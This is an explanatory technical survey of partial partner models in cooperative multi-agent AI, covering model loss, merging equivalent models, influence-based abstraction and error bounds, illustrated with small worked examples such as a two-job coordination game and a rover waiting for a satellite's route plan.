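# Partial Models of Other Agents in Cooperation: Building Them, Updating Them, and What Is Lost When They Are Incomplete

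## What it means to model a partner partially

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a warehouse robot, a program that writes code, or a person. When agents share a task, each one's best action usually depends on what the others are about to do, so each needs some way to predict its partners. An agent's partner model is whatever it uses to make those predictions, such as a table of past habits, a guess at the partner's goal, a trained neural network, or a line of text in a prompt. Such models are nearly always partial, because an agent can't see most of a partner's goals and plans, and working them out takes time it needs for the task. The agent's designer therefore has to decide what to leave out, and needs some idea of how the omissions will affect cooperation.

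Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, gives a household example. Bob plugs in a vacuum cleaner, moves the furniture away from the walls and leaves to answer the phone. Steve, tidying the next room, notices the vacuum, unplugs it and takes it away. Both men want clean rooms, but the cleaning takes longer than it should because neither pays much attention to what the other is doing. The delay comes from misunderstanding and would occur even if their goals agreed perfectly. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) distinguishes collaboration from coordination. Collaboration is the joint pursuit of a task, measured by the team's results. Coordination is handling the dependencies between the agents' actions, such as avoiding duplicated work and getting the timing right, which Bob and Steve fail to do even though they are loosely collaborating.

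### Two jobs and two kinds of partner

In a small example, two agents each pick one of two jobs, a near one and a far one, without seeing the other's pick. The team earns 10 if they pick different jobs, 4 if both pick the near one, and 0 if both pick the far one. This is a shared reward, meaning both agents receive the same number, which depends on what they do together.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. For example, a partner might follow one of two policies. A "nearest-first" partner picks the near job with probability 0.9, while a "zone keeper", which mostly looks after a distant area, picks it with probability 0.2. Each of these is a type, meaning one complete hypothesis about how a partner behaves. An agent that doesn't know which type it faces can hold a belief over types, which assigns a probability to each. If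 it considers both types equally likely, it expects the partner to pick the near job with probability 0.55.

The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most given what that partner does. Against the nearest-first partner, picking far earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and picking near earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6. The other two values are calculated the same way.

| The agent picks | Nearest-first partner | Zone keeper |
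|---|---|---|
| near | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| far | 9.0 | 2.0 |

So the agent should go far with a nearest-first partner and near with a zone keeper.

The example also has partial observability, which means that each agent sees only part of what matters. Here the partner's pick is hidden, but the partner's model would be hidden even if every action were visible. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) assumes that no agent can observe another's model directly, or alter it except by changing something the other can see. A type in this framework is richer than a habit with a probability attached, because it includes the partner's beliefs, its possible actions, what it can sense and what it wants.

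A richer model uses theory of mind, which means representing another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions to predict or explain what it does. A partner model doesn't have to go that far. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model as a function that takes some portion of the interaction so far and predicts some property of interest, such as the next action or just a label like "defensive". Under this definition, a model can be partial both in what it takes as input and in what it predicts.

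Agents most need partial models in ad hoc teamwork, where they must cooperate with partners they have never trained with or agreed anything with. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the problem: there is no prior coordination, the agent cannot control its teammates' policies, and everyone shares an objective, though some may also have private aims that don't conflict with it. Its running example is a drop-in football match among strangers, where a player may guess that a fast teammate is a good striker and play accordingly. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) studies the same problem in language models, which must adapt to each other through ordinary conversation without an agreed protocol. It found that models able to do a task alone did worse when they had to collaborate on it.

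### What a wrong model costs

Suppose the agent mistakes a zone keeper for a nearest-first partner. It goes to the far job expecting to earn 9, but four times in five the zone keeper is there too. The team earns 2 on average instead of a possible 8.8, a loss of 6.8 a round. If the agent instead mistakes a nearest-first partner for a zone keeper, it goes to the near job and earns 4.6 instead of 9, a smaller loss of 4.4.

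These numbers are model losses. In general:

model loss = value(best response to the true partner) − value(best response to the model held)

with both values measured against the same, true partner. The subtraction comes from Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, who used it in a simulated classroom where a bully tries to predict whether the teacher will punish him. That is hardly cooperation, but nothing in the arithmetic depends on the bully's motives. They noticed that the difference can come out negative, when the partner also has a wrong model and the two errors happen to help. If the partner's policy is fixed this can't happen, since by definition nothing beats the best response.

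Model loss depends on both the model an agent holds and the partner it actually meets, so we can't judge how good a partner model is without specifying which partners the agent will meet and how often.

### Why nobody holds the full model

Modelling a partner completely would avoid model loss but is difficult, first because the number of hypotheses grows quickly. Albrecht and Stone note that if a partner's behaviour depends on the last n observations, and each can take m values, an agent may have to store up to mⁿ separate distributions over the partner's actions. Five observations with ten values each give 100,000 distributions, and each needs data. More compact models reduce storage but have other problems. Learning a partner's decision rule as a finite automaton (a machine with a limited number of internal states) is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known, and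 the number of plans that could explain a sequence of actions can grow exponentially.

Pynadath and Marsella's toy classroom example shows how quickly the number of possible models grows. They describe the teacher by three weights, which sum to one and represent how much she cares about each of three students. Varying the weights in steps of 0.5 gives 6 possible teachers, steps of 0.1 give 66, and steps of 0.01 give 5,151. The teacher has seven possible reactions to each of four combinations of student behaviour, which makes 7⁴ = 2,401 policies. The amount of computation the bully needs grows exponentially with the number of teachers he considers, and Pynadath and Marsella doubt that real bullies consider even 66.

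More computing power would ease all that, but it would not remove the second difficulty, which is that the partner is modelling the agent too. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi handle this by building models in levels. At level 0 an agent treats others as noise in the environment. At level 1 it has beliefs about level-0 partners, at level 2 about partners up to level 1, and so on. If there are at most M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of Mˡ single-agent planning problems. With ten models per level, an agent at level 3 has to solve about a thousand hard problems.

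No finite level of nested modeling is enough in general, because an agent can fail to predict a partner that reasons more deeply than it does. A complete model of the partner would have to contain the partner's model of the agent, which contains the agent's model of the partner, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the impossibility of such a model to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, which also involve self-reference. They think some convergence results suggest that agents can get close to optimal play, but they leave open whether those results apply to their own framework.

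### Five ways to fall short

Partial models differ in what they lack, and the difference matters because the repairs are different.

The simplest kind of partial model leaves out a relevant variable. Suppose the zone keeper takes the near job exactly when it lies in the keeper's zone, which happens one round in five. An agent whose model omits zones predicts that its partner will go near with probability 0.2. That prediction is right on average, but the agent earns 8.8 on average, while an agent that tracked the zones would earn 10 every time. Including every variable that might matter doesn't solve the problem because, as Albrecht and Stone point out, learning then becomes too slow.

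In *The Specification Gap* (2026), agents wrote separate parts of the same program and had to infer which data structures the code relied on, such as a list or a dictionary. Their combined work scored 25 to 39 percentage points lower than a single agent's. In an experiment that varied who could see the set-up code, the missing information accounted for 11 to 15 points and coordination itself for 16 to 20, so supplying the information would have closed less than half the gap.

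Other models have the right variables but hypotheses that are too coarse. Suppose nearest-first partners and zone keepers are equally common, and an agent treats them all as "colleagues" who go near with probability 0.55. Its best response is to go near, which is right with every zone keeper but loses 4.4 a round with every nearest-first partner. More observation won't help while the agent has only one category for both. A distinction between partners is worth drawing when it changes what the agent should do.

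The problem is worse when none of the agent's hypotheses matches the partner's true behaviour. For example, a partner might strictly alternate between near and far, starting with near. An agent that knows only the two types, and starts by giving them equal probability, will use Bayes' rule to reweight them by how probable each made the actions it saw. After ten rounds it puts about 95% on the zone keeper, and its confidence keeps growing. It goes near every round and earns 7 on average, where the right model would earn 10. Albrecht and Stone stress that such beliefs measure only how plausible the hypotheses are relative to one another, so nearly all the probability can settle on a model that is badly wrong. But they also cite experiments in a grid-world pursuit game in which an agent did well with partners outside its set of types, as long as the set contained a similar enough type.

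Agents also differ in their reasoning order, the number of layers of "what you think I will do" that they consider. If both agents went near last round, an order-0 agent, which ignores the partner's reasoning, expects the partner to go near again and so goes far. Two order-0 agents therefore both go far and earn 0. An order-1 agent foresees an order-0 partner's move and stays near, and that pair earns 10. Two order-1 agents both stay near and earn 4. Reasoning at a higher order can thus help or hurt, depending on the partner's order. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports a similar problem among agents built on language models. They coordinated best when their orders were aligned, and in one pairing of order-1 agents, each assumed that the other would change its choice after a failed round.

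Finally, a model can be right when the agent forms it but later become outdated. If a nearest-first partner turns zone keeper halfway through the day, an agent that keeps going far loses 6.8 a round from then on. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in software work. Two coding agents added different features to separate copies of one program and could message each other in a chat channel. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of late 2025, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both features. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% of them to wrong expectations, in which one agent had clearly said what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.

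### Predicting well and earning well

Predictive accuracy can be a badly misleading measure of how useful a partner model is. Let p be the probability that the partner goes near. The agent earns 10 − 6p by going near and 10p by going far, and these are equal at p = 0.625. Any model that puts p on the correct side of 0.625 leads to the best response, however inaccurate it is. Suppose the partner is nearest-first, with a true p of 0.9. If the model puts p at 0.65, it is off by 0.25, but the agent still goes far and loses nothing. If the model puts p at 0.60, it is only slightly less accurate, but the agent goes near and loses 4.4.

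When the model is on the wrong side, the loss is |16p − 10|, where p is the partner's true probability. The loss depends on how much the choice matters with that particular partner, not on the size of the prediction error. This is why the two mistaken identities above lead to different losses. Pynadath and Marsella give an example where a wrong model loses nothing. If the onlooking student will laugh along whatever the teacher does, the bully can be quite wrong about whether the teacher punishes onlookers and be no worse off.

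Conversely, an agent can predict its partner well and still earn little reward. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, compared two agents built on language models in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The first interrupted its own plan when the partner's actions contradicted its estimate, and the second did not revise its beliefs during play. In the game's open kitchen, they correctly identified what the partner was doing 79% and 78% of the time. Even when it was correct, the first agent chose or continued something that didn't complement the partner's work 20% of the time, compared with 41% for the second. The first agent earned at least twice as much reward with two of the three groups of partners (1,533 against 732, and 1,420 against 549). It earned less with the third, 337 against 388, so acting promptly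 on a correct estimate doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

Model loss, as defined above, does not measure this failure. Under that definition, the agent plays the best response to whatever model it holds, so an agent that knows its partner has changed but finishes the old job anyway has a model loss of zero.

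## Deciding which differences between partners can be ignored

A designer can use model loss before the agent meets any partners. If mistaking one type of partner for another would not hurt the team's performance, the agent can drop one of the two from its list, which reduces the work of updating its beliefs and planning. Pynadath and Marsella turned this idea into three tests for merging models, each more lenient than the last.

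### Three tests for merging two models

The agent starts with an empty list and compares each candidate model in turn with the models already on the list. It adds the candidate only if none of them match. The tests differ in what counts as a match.

Under behaviour equivalence, two models match if they predict the same policy. To check this, the agent works out what a partner with each model's beliefs and preferences would do in every situation, then compares the results. In the two-job example, one partner might choose the near job with probability 0.9 because it dislikes long trips, and another might do so because its battery is low. The agent can treat them as one type, since their reasons don't change the team's reward. Pynadath and Marsella mention, however, that some teams benefit directly when their members hold the same beliefs about the plan, so two partners who act alike can still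 differ in value to such a team.

Utility equivalence also merges models that predict different behaviour, provided that confusing them doesn't reduce what the agent earns. The agent works out its best response to the candidate and its best response to the listed model, then compares what each would earn with the candidate as partner. Suppose a "short-hauler" goes near with probability 0.7. It is less predictable than a nearest-first partner, but the agent should go far with both. The agent earns 7 with the short-hauler whichever of the two it believes its partner is, so it can leave the short-hauler off the list.

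Approximate utility equivalence merges a candidate into a listed model when the model loss from mistaking it for that model is at most a threshold θ. Setting θ to zero gives utility equivalence. Against a partner that goes near with probability 0.6, the best response is to go near, which earns 6.4. An agent that mistakes this partner for a nearest-first one goes far and earns 6.0. The model loss is 0.4, so any θ of 0.4 or more merges the two. A designer can also compute all the losses and then pick a threshold that gives a list of manageable length.

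### How far the list shrinks

Pynadath and Marsella tried the tests in their simulated classroom, giving the bully the list of 66 candidate teachers. They also used 66 types of bully, which differed in how much they cared about their own power, the onlooker's approval and hurting the victim. Each type ran the tests on all 66 teachers.

Behaviour equivalence alone cut the list to four or five models. Across all 4,356 pairings of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only 8 of her 2,401 possible policies. Most of the others make no sense for her. For instance, she would never punish good behaviour and leave bullying unpunished, because every bully prefers to avoid punishment.

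Utility equivalence cut the list further, to between two and four models. A bully who cares only about hurting the victim can ignore whether the teacher will punish him, but not whether she will punish the onlooker, because the onlooker's laughter adds to the harm. The table shows how many types of bully needed each number of models. The last four columns show the tolerated loss as a share of expected utility.

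| Models needed | Same behaviour | No loss | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 29 | 52 |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 45 | 44 | 35 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 47 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven types of bully need only one model if they accept a 10% loss, so they can treat all teachers alike. Another type still needs four models even if it accepts a 25% loss, and dropping any of the four can reduce its expected utility by up to half. All these bullies faced the same 66 teachers, so the number of models needed depends on which agent is doing the modelling, and two members of a team may need quite different models of a third.

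The classroom example is not cooperative, but its tests also apply to teams because they refer only to the modeller's own reward, which in a team is the shared one. The size of the reduction in models does not carry over, because part of it comes from assuming that the teacher knows the bully's true preferences and responds to them optimally, which leads many different teachers to the same policy. Human partners who misread the agent or act from habit would probably behave in more varied ways, so fewer models would match.

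### Merging partners in a cooperative game

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) applies a similar idea to teammates. It defines a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible teammate. A coverage set is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some teammate without a best response in the set. In the two-job example, "go near" and "go far" form a minimum coverage set, however many types of partner there are.

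One of their test games shows how much approximate merging can depend on details. Two agents walk to corners of a grid, and the shared reward depends on which corners they reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Pynadath and Marsella's procedure checks the loss from mistaking one partner for another in only one direction. If the designer tolerates some loss, the number of models the agent keeps can therefore depend on the order in which it considers the partners. For example, there may be four types of partner, each of which always heads for its own corner. The best response is to go to the same corner, so utility equivalence merges none of them. With a tolerated loss of 2 and the order A, B, C, D, the agent keeps A and B, because mistaking B for A earns 0 instead of 10. It then merges C into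 A, because mistaking C for A earns 6 instead of 8, and merges D for the same reason. In the order C, D, A, B, it keeps C and D, and also A, because mistaking A for C earns 6 instead of 10. It keeps B for the same reason, and so ends up with four models instead of two. A designer who uses a threshold should compute the losses in both directions before merging anything.

Leaving out a class of partner can hurt performance. Rahman and colleagues compared their method of generating training partners with two earlier methods. In this game, only theirs found partners for all four corners, and agents trained with those partners scored significantly higher with unfamiliar teammates. The methods also differ in other ways, so the missing corners may not explain the whole gap.

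Tests based on reward have another weakness. They measure what the agent loses when it is certain of the wrong model, but an agent usually spreads its belief over several models. Suppose it has merged the short-hauler, who goes near with probability 0.7, into the nearest-first type (0.9). The utility test allows this because the merge loses no reward when the agent is certain of the type. The agent now believes with probability 0.75 that it faces the merged type and with probability 0.25 that it faces a zone keeper (0.2). It calculates a 0.725 chance that the partner goes near, so it goes far. If the merged type is really a short-hauler, the correct figure is 0.575, and the agent should go near. It then earns 5.75 on average instead of 6.55, a loss of 0.8 a round. Behaviour equivalence avoids this problem because it merges only models that make identical predictions.

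### Merging models in influence diagrams

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for uncertain facts, choices and rewards. An interactive dynamic influence diagram repeats the graph over several time steps and adds a node that holds the candidate models of another agent. *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2012) used behavioural equivalence to keep the number of models in that node small.

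The number of candidate models can grow at each step because each model includes the partner's beliefs, which change with what the partner does and observes. With M initial models and a partner that has A actions and O possible observations, there can be up to M(AO)ᵗ models after t steps. In one cooperative test problem, two agents maintain a machine, and each has four actions and two possible observations. Fifty initial models could become 25,600 after three steps.

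The exact method solves each initial model to get its policy tree, a plan that branches on each possible observation. It groups models with identical trees, keeps one from each group, and gives it the group's total probability. Zeng and Doshi proved that this leaves the agent's optimal plan unchanged. They also merged the trees into a single graph that includes each shared part only once. Before updating a model, the method looks up the behaviour that would result. If another model already covers that behaviour, the method adds the probability to that model instead of creating a new one.

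The approximate method solves K randomly chosen models, plus any others whose beliefs are more than a distance ε from those of all K. It gives each remaining model the solution of the nearest solved one. Another method, action equivalence, groups models that predict the same action at the current step, even if their predictions differ later, so there are never more groups than actions.

The time savings were large. The table gives solution times for problems with two levels of nested beliefs, including the non-cooperative "tiger" problem, in which agents listen at doors that hide a tiger or a pot of gold.

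| Problem | No merging | Exact | Approximate | By action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, 4 steps | 5 min 12 s | 1.11 s | 0.33 s | 0.58 s |
| Machine, 10 steps | out of memory | 20 min 36 s | 3 min 36 s | 2 min 15 s |
| Tiger, 3 steps | 3 min 24 s | 10.97 s | 4.63 s | 3.11 s |
| Tiger, 10 steps | out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 27 min 36 s | 16 min 54 s |

For these timings, Zeng and Doshi tuned the approximate methods to give plans of similar quality, but grouping by action can make plans much worse because it breaks the link between what a partner does now and what it does later. In the tiger problem, the agent could come to expect its partner to open the right door, listen, and then open either door, a sequence that none of the original models allowed. The loss was clearest in a simulation where a drone pursued a fugitive. On the larger of two grids, planning six steps ahead, grouping by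 action took 2 minutes 12 seconds, compared with 10 minutes 18 seconds for the approximate method, but earned about 62% as much reward.

Exact merging doesn't always shrink the list greatly. In the drone simulation, it sorted 30 models of the fugitive into 16 groups, a much smaller reduction than in the classroom.

### Solving the models in order to discard them

One objection to merging equivalent models is that an agent has to solve two models to find out that they are equivalent, and solving models is the work it hoped to avoid. Zeng and Doshi concede this for exact equivalence. In the classroom example, the bully's solver tries all 2,401 policies for each of the 66 teacher models, so it evaluates 158,466 policies before it can merge them all.

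The timings above address part of the objection. On the four-step machine problem, the exact method is hundreds of times faster than not merging, even though it solves every initial model, because each model it removes at the start would have led to many more later. A designer can also run the tests once in advance and reuse the short list while the task stays the same. Neither point helps if there are too many candidates to solve even once, or if every new task needs a new list.

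Pynadath and Marsella suggest comparing a candidate with a random sample of the listed models, or comparing two policies in a random sample of situations. They report no tests of either shortcut. Skipping situations is riskier than skipping models, because it can merge partners who differ, whereas skipping models only leaves duplicates on the list, which waste time. Two policies might differ in only one situation out of a hundred, such as an emergency, and checking twenty at random would miss that difference 80% of the time.

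They also suggest comparing a model only with its neighbours, such as teachers with nearly the same weights. The approximate method of Zeng and Doshi goes further, since it never solves a model that has a solved neighbour. In their experiments with 100 candidate models, the reward approached that of the exact method as K rose and ε fell. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. If the method solves any more deeply nested models exactly, the error in the partner's predicted value over T steps is at most

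(R_max − R_min) × T² × ε

where R_max and R_min are the partner's highest and lowest rewards in a step. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, this equals ten times the range of rewards, which is already the largest error possible. If the method approximates the nested models too, Zeng and Doshi have no useful bound.

The bound also measures the wrong loss for a team, because it covers the value the partner expects rather than what the agent earns by relying on the prediction. Suppose a partner always takes the job it believes is closer, and the two jobs are almost equally far away. A tiny difference in its belief is enough to change which job it takes. The partner expects almost the same value either way, but an agent that borrowed the neighbouring model's solution goes to the same job as its partner, and the team earns 4 or 0 instead of 10. Borrowing is also riskier when the candidates have different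 rewards, since they may well act differently even if their beliefs are similar.

A third approach is to compare only part of each policy, because policy trees grow quickly. With five possible observations and eight steps, one tree has 5⁷ = 78,125 paths. *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models* (Zeng, Doshi and colleagues, 2011) compares the first few steps of two trees and then the partner's updated beliefs at the end of each path. If the actions in those steps match and the beliefs are close, the rest of the two plans will probably match too.

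How many steps to compare depends on how fast the two models' beliefs converge. Let D₀ be the initial divergence between the beliefs, and γ the mixing rate, a number between 0 and 1 such that each step shrinks the divergence by a factor of at least 1 − γ. To bring the divergence down to about ε, the comparison has to run for roughly

q = ln(ε / D₀) / ln(1 − γ)

steps, rounded down and never more than the whole plan. If D₀ is 1 and ε is 0.1, a mixing rate of 0.5 gives three steps and a rate of 0.2 gives ten.

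Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2012), in *Improved Use of Partial Policies for Identifying Behavioral Equivalence*, made the comparison incremental by extending both trees one step at a time. Their method rejects the match at the first difference in action and stops following a path once the beliefs at its end are within ε of each other. On a drone problem eight steps long, comparing whole trees took 161 seconds, comparing partial trees of fixed depth took 27, and the incremental method took 19, with plans of similar quality. For a larger grid with the same number of steps, they report only the incremental method's time, 60 seconds.

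The incremental method has a looser error bound than the fixed-depth one because it can stop earlier. When the mixing rate is zero, as in the tiger problem, the formula gives no depth for either method, and the designer has to set a limit by hand. Partial trees are also a less complete answer to the objection than borrowing is. They save the work of storing and comparing complete plans, but the agent still has to do some solving, because the best first action in an eight-step problem can depend on the other seven steps.

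Compressing or pruning the list of candidate models does not add a partner type that was missing from it. *Variational Auto-encoder Based Solutions to Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2024) points out that the remaining models can also behave similarly, which limits the decisions the agent will consider. To address this, it uses a neural network to generate new candidate behaviours.

### Recording only what a partner can bring about

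A designer can avoid much of this work by deciding in advance to ignore how a partner does things. *Learning of Agent Capability Models with Applications in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a capability as the ability to get from one partly described situation to another, by any sequence of actions. In its example, a manager may never see whether a temporary delivery worker carried a parcel, remembered to bring a trolley or rented one, but does know how many parcels arrived. A capability model stores the probability that the worker can deliver a parcel, given facts such as whether a trolley is available.

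The agent can learn these probabilities from the start and end of each job. For each combination of relevant facts, it counts successes and failures. If both counts start at 1 and the worker delivers eight parcels out of ten, the counts become 9 and 3, and the estimated probability of success is 9/12 = 0.75. If deliveries succeed more often with a trolley, a robot can put one in the van every morning without knowing anything else about how the worker does the job.

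The approach has several drawbacks. A human expert has to supply the causal links between the facts. A plan built on such a model specifies the result the partner should achieve but not the steps. The partner may change other things along the way, so uncertainty about the situation grows after each human contribution. Zhang and Kambhampati also report no experiments.

In the two-job example, a capability model leaves out too much. A nearest-first partner and a zone keeper can both do either job, so their capability models are identical, but mistaking one for the other worsens the team's result by 4.4 or 6.8 per round. A capability model is enough when the result depends on whether a partner can do something, but not when it depends on which of several feasible things the partner will choose to do now.

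It can be hard to tell whether a partner is unable to do something or chooses not to. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may be unable to lift it or may prefer not to. If they can't lift it, the robot can expect that limit to apply in other tasks too, whereas most preferences that agents learn are specific to one task.

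The method describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities. A simulated household had 20 of them, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible partners. Judging exactly how well each one fits the evidence would require solving a planning problem for every partner, so the robot samples some of them, plans the task as if each were true, and keeps those whose plans resemble what the team did. After five tasks, its estimates were almost entirely correct. The share of the robot's actions that the simulated human had to correct fell from about 75% to under 30% with a highly capable partner, and to under 5% with a less capable one.

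That simulation was favourable because the human planned optimally and could overrule the robot's mistakes. In the cooking game Overcooked, where many different plans work about equally well, the estimates improved but stayed less accurate than in the simulation. Tisnikar and colleagues also recorded 225 games by 15 people, who often departed from the single plan the method expected. Comparing each person's play with several plans for every set of capabilities improved the estimates substantially but required more planning for each hypothesis.

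## Modelling only the partner's effects on one's own task

A capability model describes what a partner can bring about, but a team often depends on when the partner does it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter who may not need to know how the cook prepares a dish, only how long it will take. The paper's method, influence-based abstraction, keeps the part of the world that matters to one agent and replaces everything else, including partners, with a prediction of its effects on that part.

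The same idea applies when the influence comes from a natural process instead of another agent. *A Blog about Influence* (Oliehoek, Congeduti and colleagues, 2022) describes planning a walk across the Dutch tidal flats. The walker has to know when the lowest stretch of the route will flood, but can ignore how the moon, wind and water produce the tide.

### Building the smaller problem

Suppose a rover has to reach a target on another planet, and a satellite can help by computing a route plan. The satellite also has a battery to manage and other rovers to serve. The rover's designer can reduce this to a small problem in four steps.

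The designer first chooses the local variables, which must include everything that directly affects the rover's rewards or observations. Here they are the rover's position and whether a route plan is available. The designer can leave out only variables that the rover never observes, because throwing away an observation usually lowers the reward the rover can earn.

Next, the designer identifies the influence sources, which are the outside variables or actions that directly affect a local variable. The rover's problem has one source, the satellite's decision to compute a plan. The battery affects the rover only through that decision.

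The third step is to find which part of the rover's own history is enough to predict the source. Once the rover knows this part, called a d-separating set or separating history, the rest of its history gives no further information about the source. Here, the separating history is the record of whether a plan was available at each step. If a plan stays available once it arrives, the rover only has to remember whether and when it arrived.

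Separating histories can be longer and less obvious. In another problem from Oliehoek and colleagues, two robots search a house for a lost object, and both know immediately when either detects it. To predict where its partner is, a robot must track its own past locations, where the object may be and whether anyone has found it. If the object is still missing, the partner has probably not spent much time near it.

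Finally, the rover plans using only the local variables and the separating history. If u is a value of the source and D is the separating history, then

P(next local state | local state, action, D) = Σᵤ P(next local state | local state, action, u) × I(u | D)

where I(u | D) is the influence, the probability of each value of the source given D.

For example, suppose the satellite's battery is equally likely to be strong or weak. At each step, the satellite sends a plan with probability 0.5 if the battery is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. At first the rover expects a plan at the next step with probability 0.30. Each step without one makes a weak battery more likely, so the probability falls to 0.24, then 0.19, then 0.16. The rover can use this sequence without representing the battery.

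Now suppose the rover has one chance to cross a crater. Success is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.6 without a plan and 0.9 with one. A plan therefore adds 3 to the rover's expected reward. If each step of waiting subtracts 0.5, the rover should wait as long as the chance of getting a plan at the next step is above 0.5/3, or about 0.17. It waits for up to three steps and then crosses anyway.

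### Why the exact version loses nothing and is rarely affordable

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling first stated the method in general form in *Influence-Based Abstraction for Multiagent Systems* (2012), and their later paper has the complete proof that it is lossless. The outside world can affect the local variables only through the sources, and the separating history predicts the sources just as accurately as the agent's whole history would. The small model therefore predicts local states, observations and rewards exactly as the full model would. Each of the agent's policies has the same value in both models, so a best response computed in the small model is also a best response in the full one.

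The method also merges some equivalent models. The rover can model two satellites with different batteries and duties as the same partner if they send plans with the same probabilities. Some planners for cooperative teams therefore search through possible influences instead of joint policies, since there can be far fewer influences.

However, the designer still has to compute the influence. In the crater example, the rover can plan without considering the battery, but the designer has to reason about the battery to get the sequence 0.30, 0.24, 0.19. In general, the designer has to solve such a problem for every possible separating history, and each problem may involve everything outside the local model. Over 20 steps, a yes-or-no variable that can switch back and forth has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories, compared with 21 if it can switch on but not off.

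Oliehoek and colleagues note that the method does not always save computation. The exact version is worthwhile when the problem has a convenient structure, as with a plan that never expires, or when the agent will plan many times against the same influence. Otherwise the designer has to approximate.

### What an approximate prediction can cost

In *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020) replace the exact influence with a learned one. They run the full simulation a limited number of times while the agent explores, and record the separating histories and the values of the sources. They train a neural network to predict those values from the histories, then plan in the local model using its predictions. This saves time because planning needs many more runs than training does, and the small local model runs faster than the full simulation.

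They measure the network's error by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities. If the true chance of a plan is 0.30 and the network predicts 0.35, the distance is 0.05 for "plan" plus 0.05 for "no plan", or 0.10. Their main result limits the model loss over the whole task:

loss ≤ 2h²|R| × (largest L1 error over all times and separating histories)

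where h is the horizon, the number of steps in the task, and |R| is the largest absolute reward in a single step.

The first of the proof's two steps relates the loss to errors in the predicted next state, using a result from *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (Mastin and Jaillet, 2012). The factor of 2 arises because the agent can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses. The h² arises because the model can be wrong at each of h steps, and each error can distort the predicted reward from all the remaining steps.

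The second step shows that the L1 error in the next state's probabilities is never larger than the L1 error in the influence. These probabilities are an average over the values of the sources, weighted by the influence, so shifting the weights by some total amount can't shift the average by more than that amount. The error can shrink at this step if different values of a source have similar effects, but not if the satellite's decision completely determines whether the rover has a plan.

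The bound is quite loose. With h = 10 and |R| = 1, an L1 error of 0.1 gives a bound of 20. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the best and worst possible totals differ by only 20, so no policy could lose more than that. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum loss is 10. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 2, which is small enough to be informative.

Some of the looseness is easy to remove. Mastin and Jaillet's own inequality is tighter than the version Congeduti and colleagues use, and they also derive an exact worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, get to the same figure by tracking how much probability the true and approximate models still have in common. If the L1 error is ε, at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the shared probability survives each step. With ε = 0.1, the two models still agree on at least 60% of the probability after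 ten steps. Older proofs add a full new error at every step, so over a long task they can count more misplaced probability than there is. For rewards between 0 and R, the corrected bound is

loss ≤ 2R × [h − (2/ε)(1 − (1 − ε/2)ʰ)]

The table compares the bounds for ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Largest L1 error | Congeduti and colleagues | Mastin and Jaillet, simple form | Exact worst case |
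|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 4.5 | 3.95 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

For these two cases, Mastin and Jaillet constructed a problem in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to the value in the last column, so no formula that uses only the error, the horizon and the range of rewards can improve on that value. They think such problems are unlikely to arise in practice.

The actual loss can be far below any of these bounds. In the two-job example, an agent that expects a nearest-first partner to choose the near job with probability 0.65 instead of 0.9 loses nothing, although its L1 error is 0.5. Congeduti and colleagues' bound on this loss is 40 if a round counts as two steps, picking a job and then collecting up to 10.

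Another difficulty is that the bound depends on the largest error, while training a network reduces the average error. Congeduti and colleagues trained theirs with cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving low probability to what happened. They proved a version of the bound that uses a closely related quantity, and argue that a low average error will often mean a low maximum. That seems reasonable for common histories but less so for rare ones. A network could be perfect on 99 histories out of 100 and completely wrong on the last, such as an emergency in which the partner behaves unusually.

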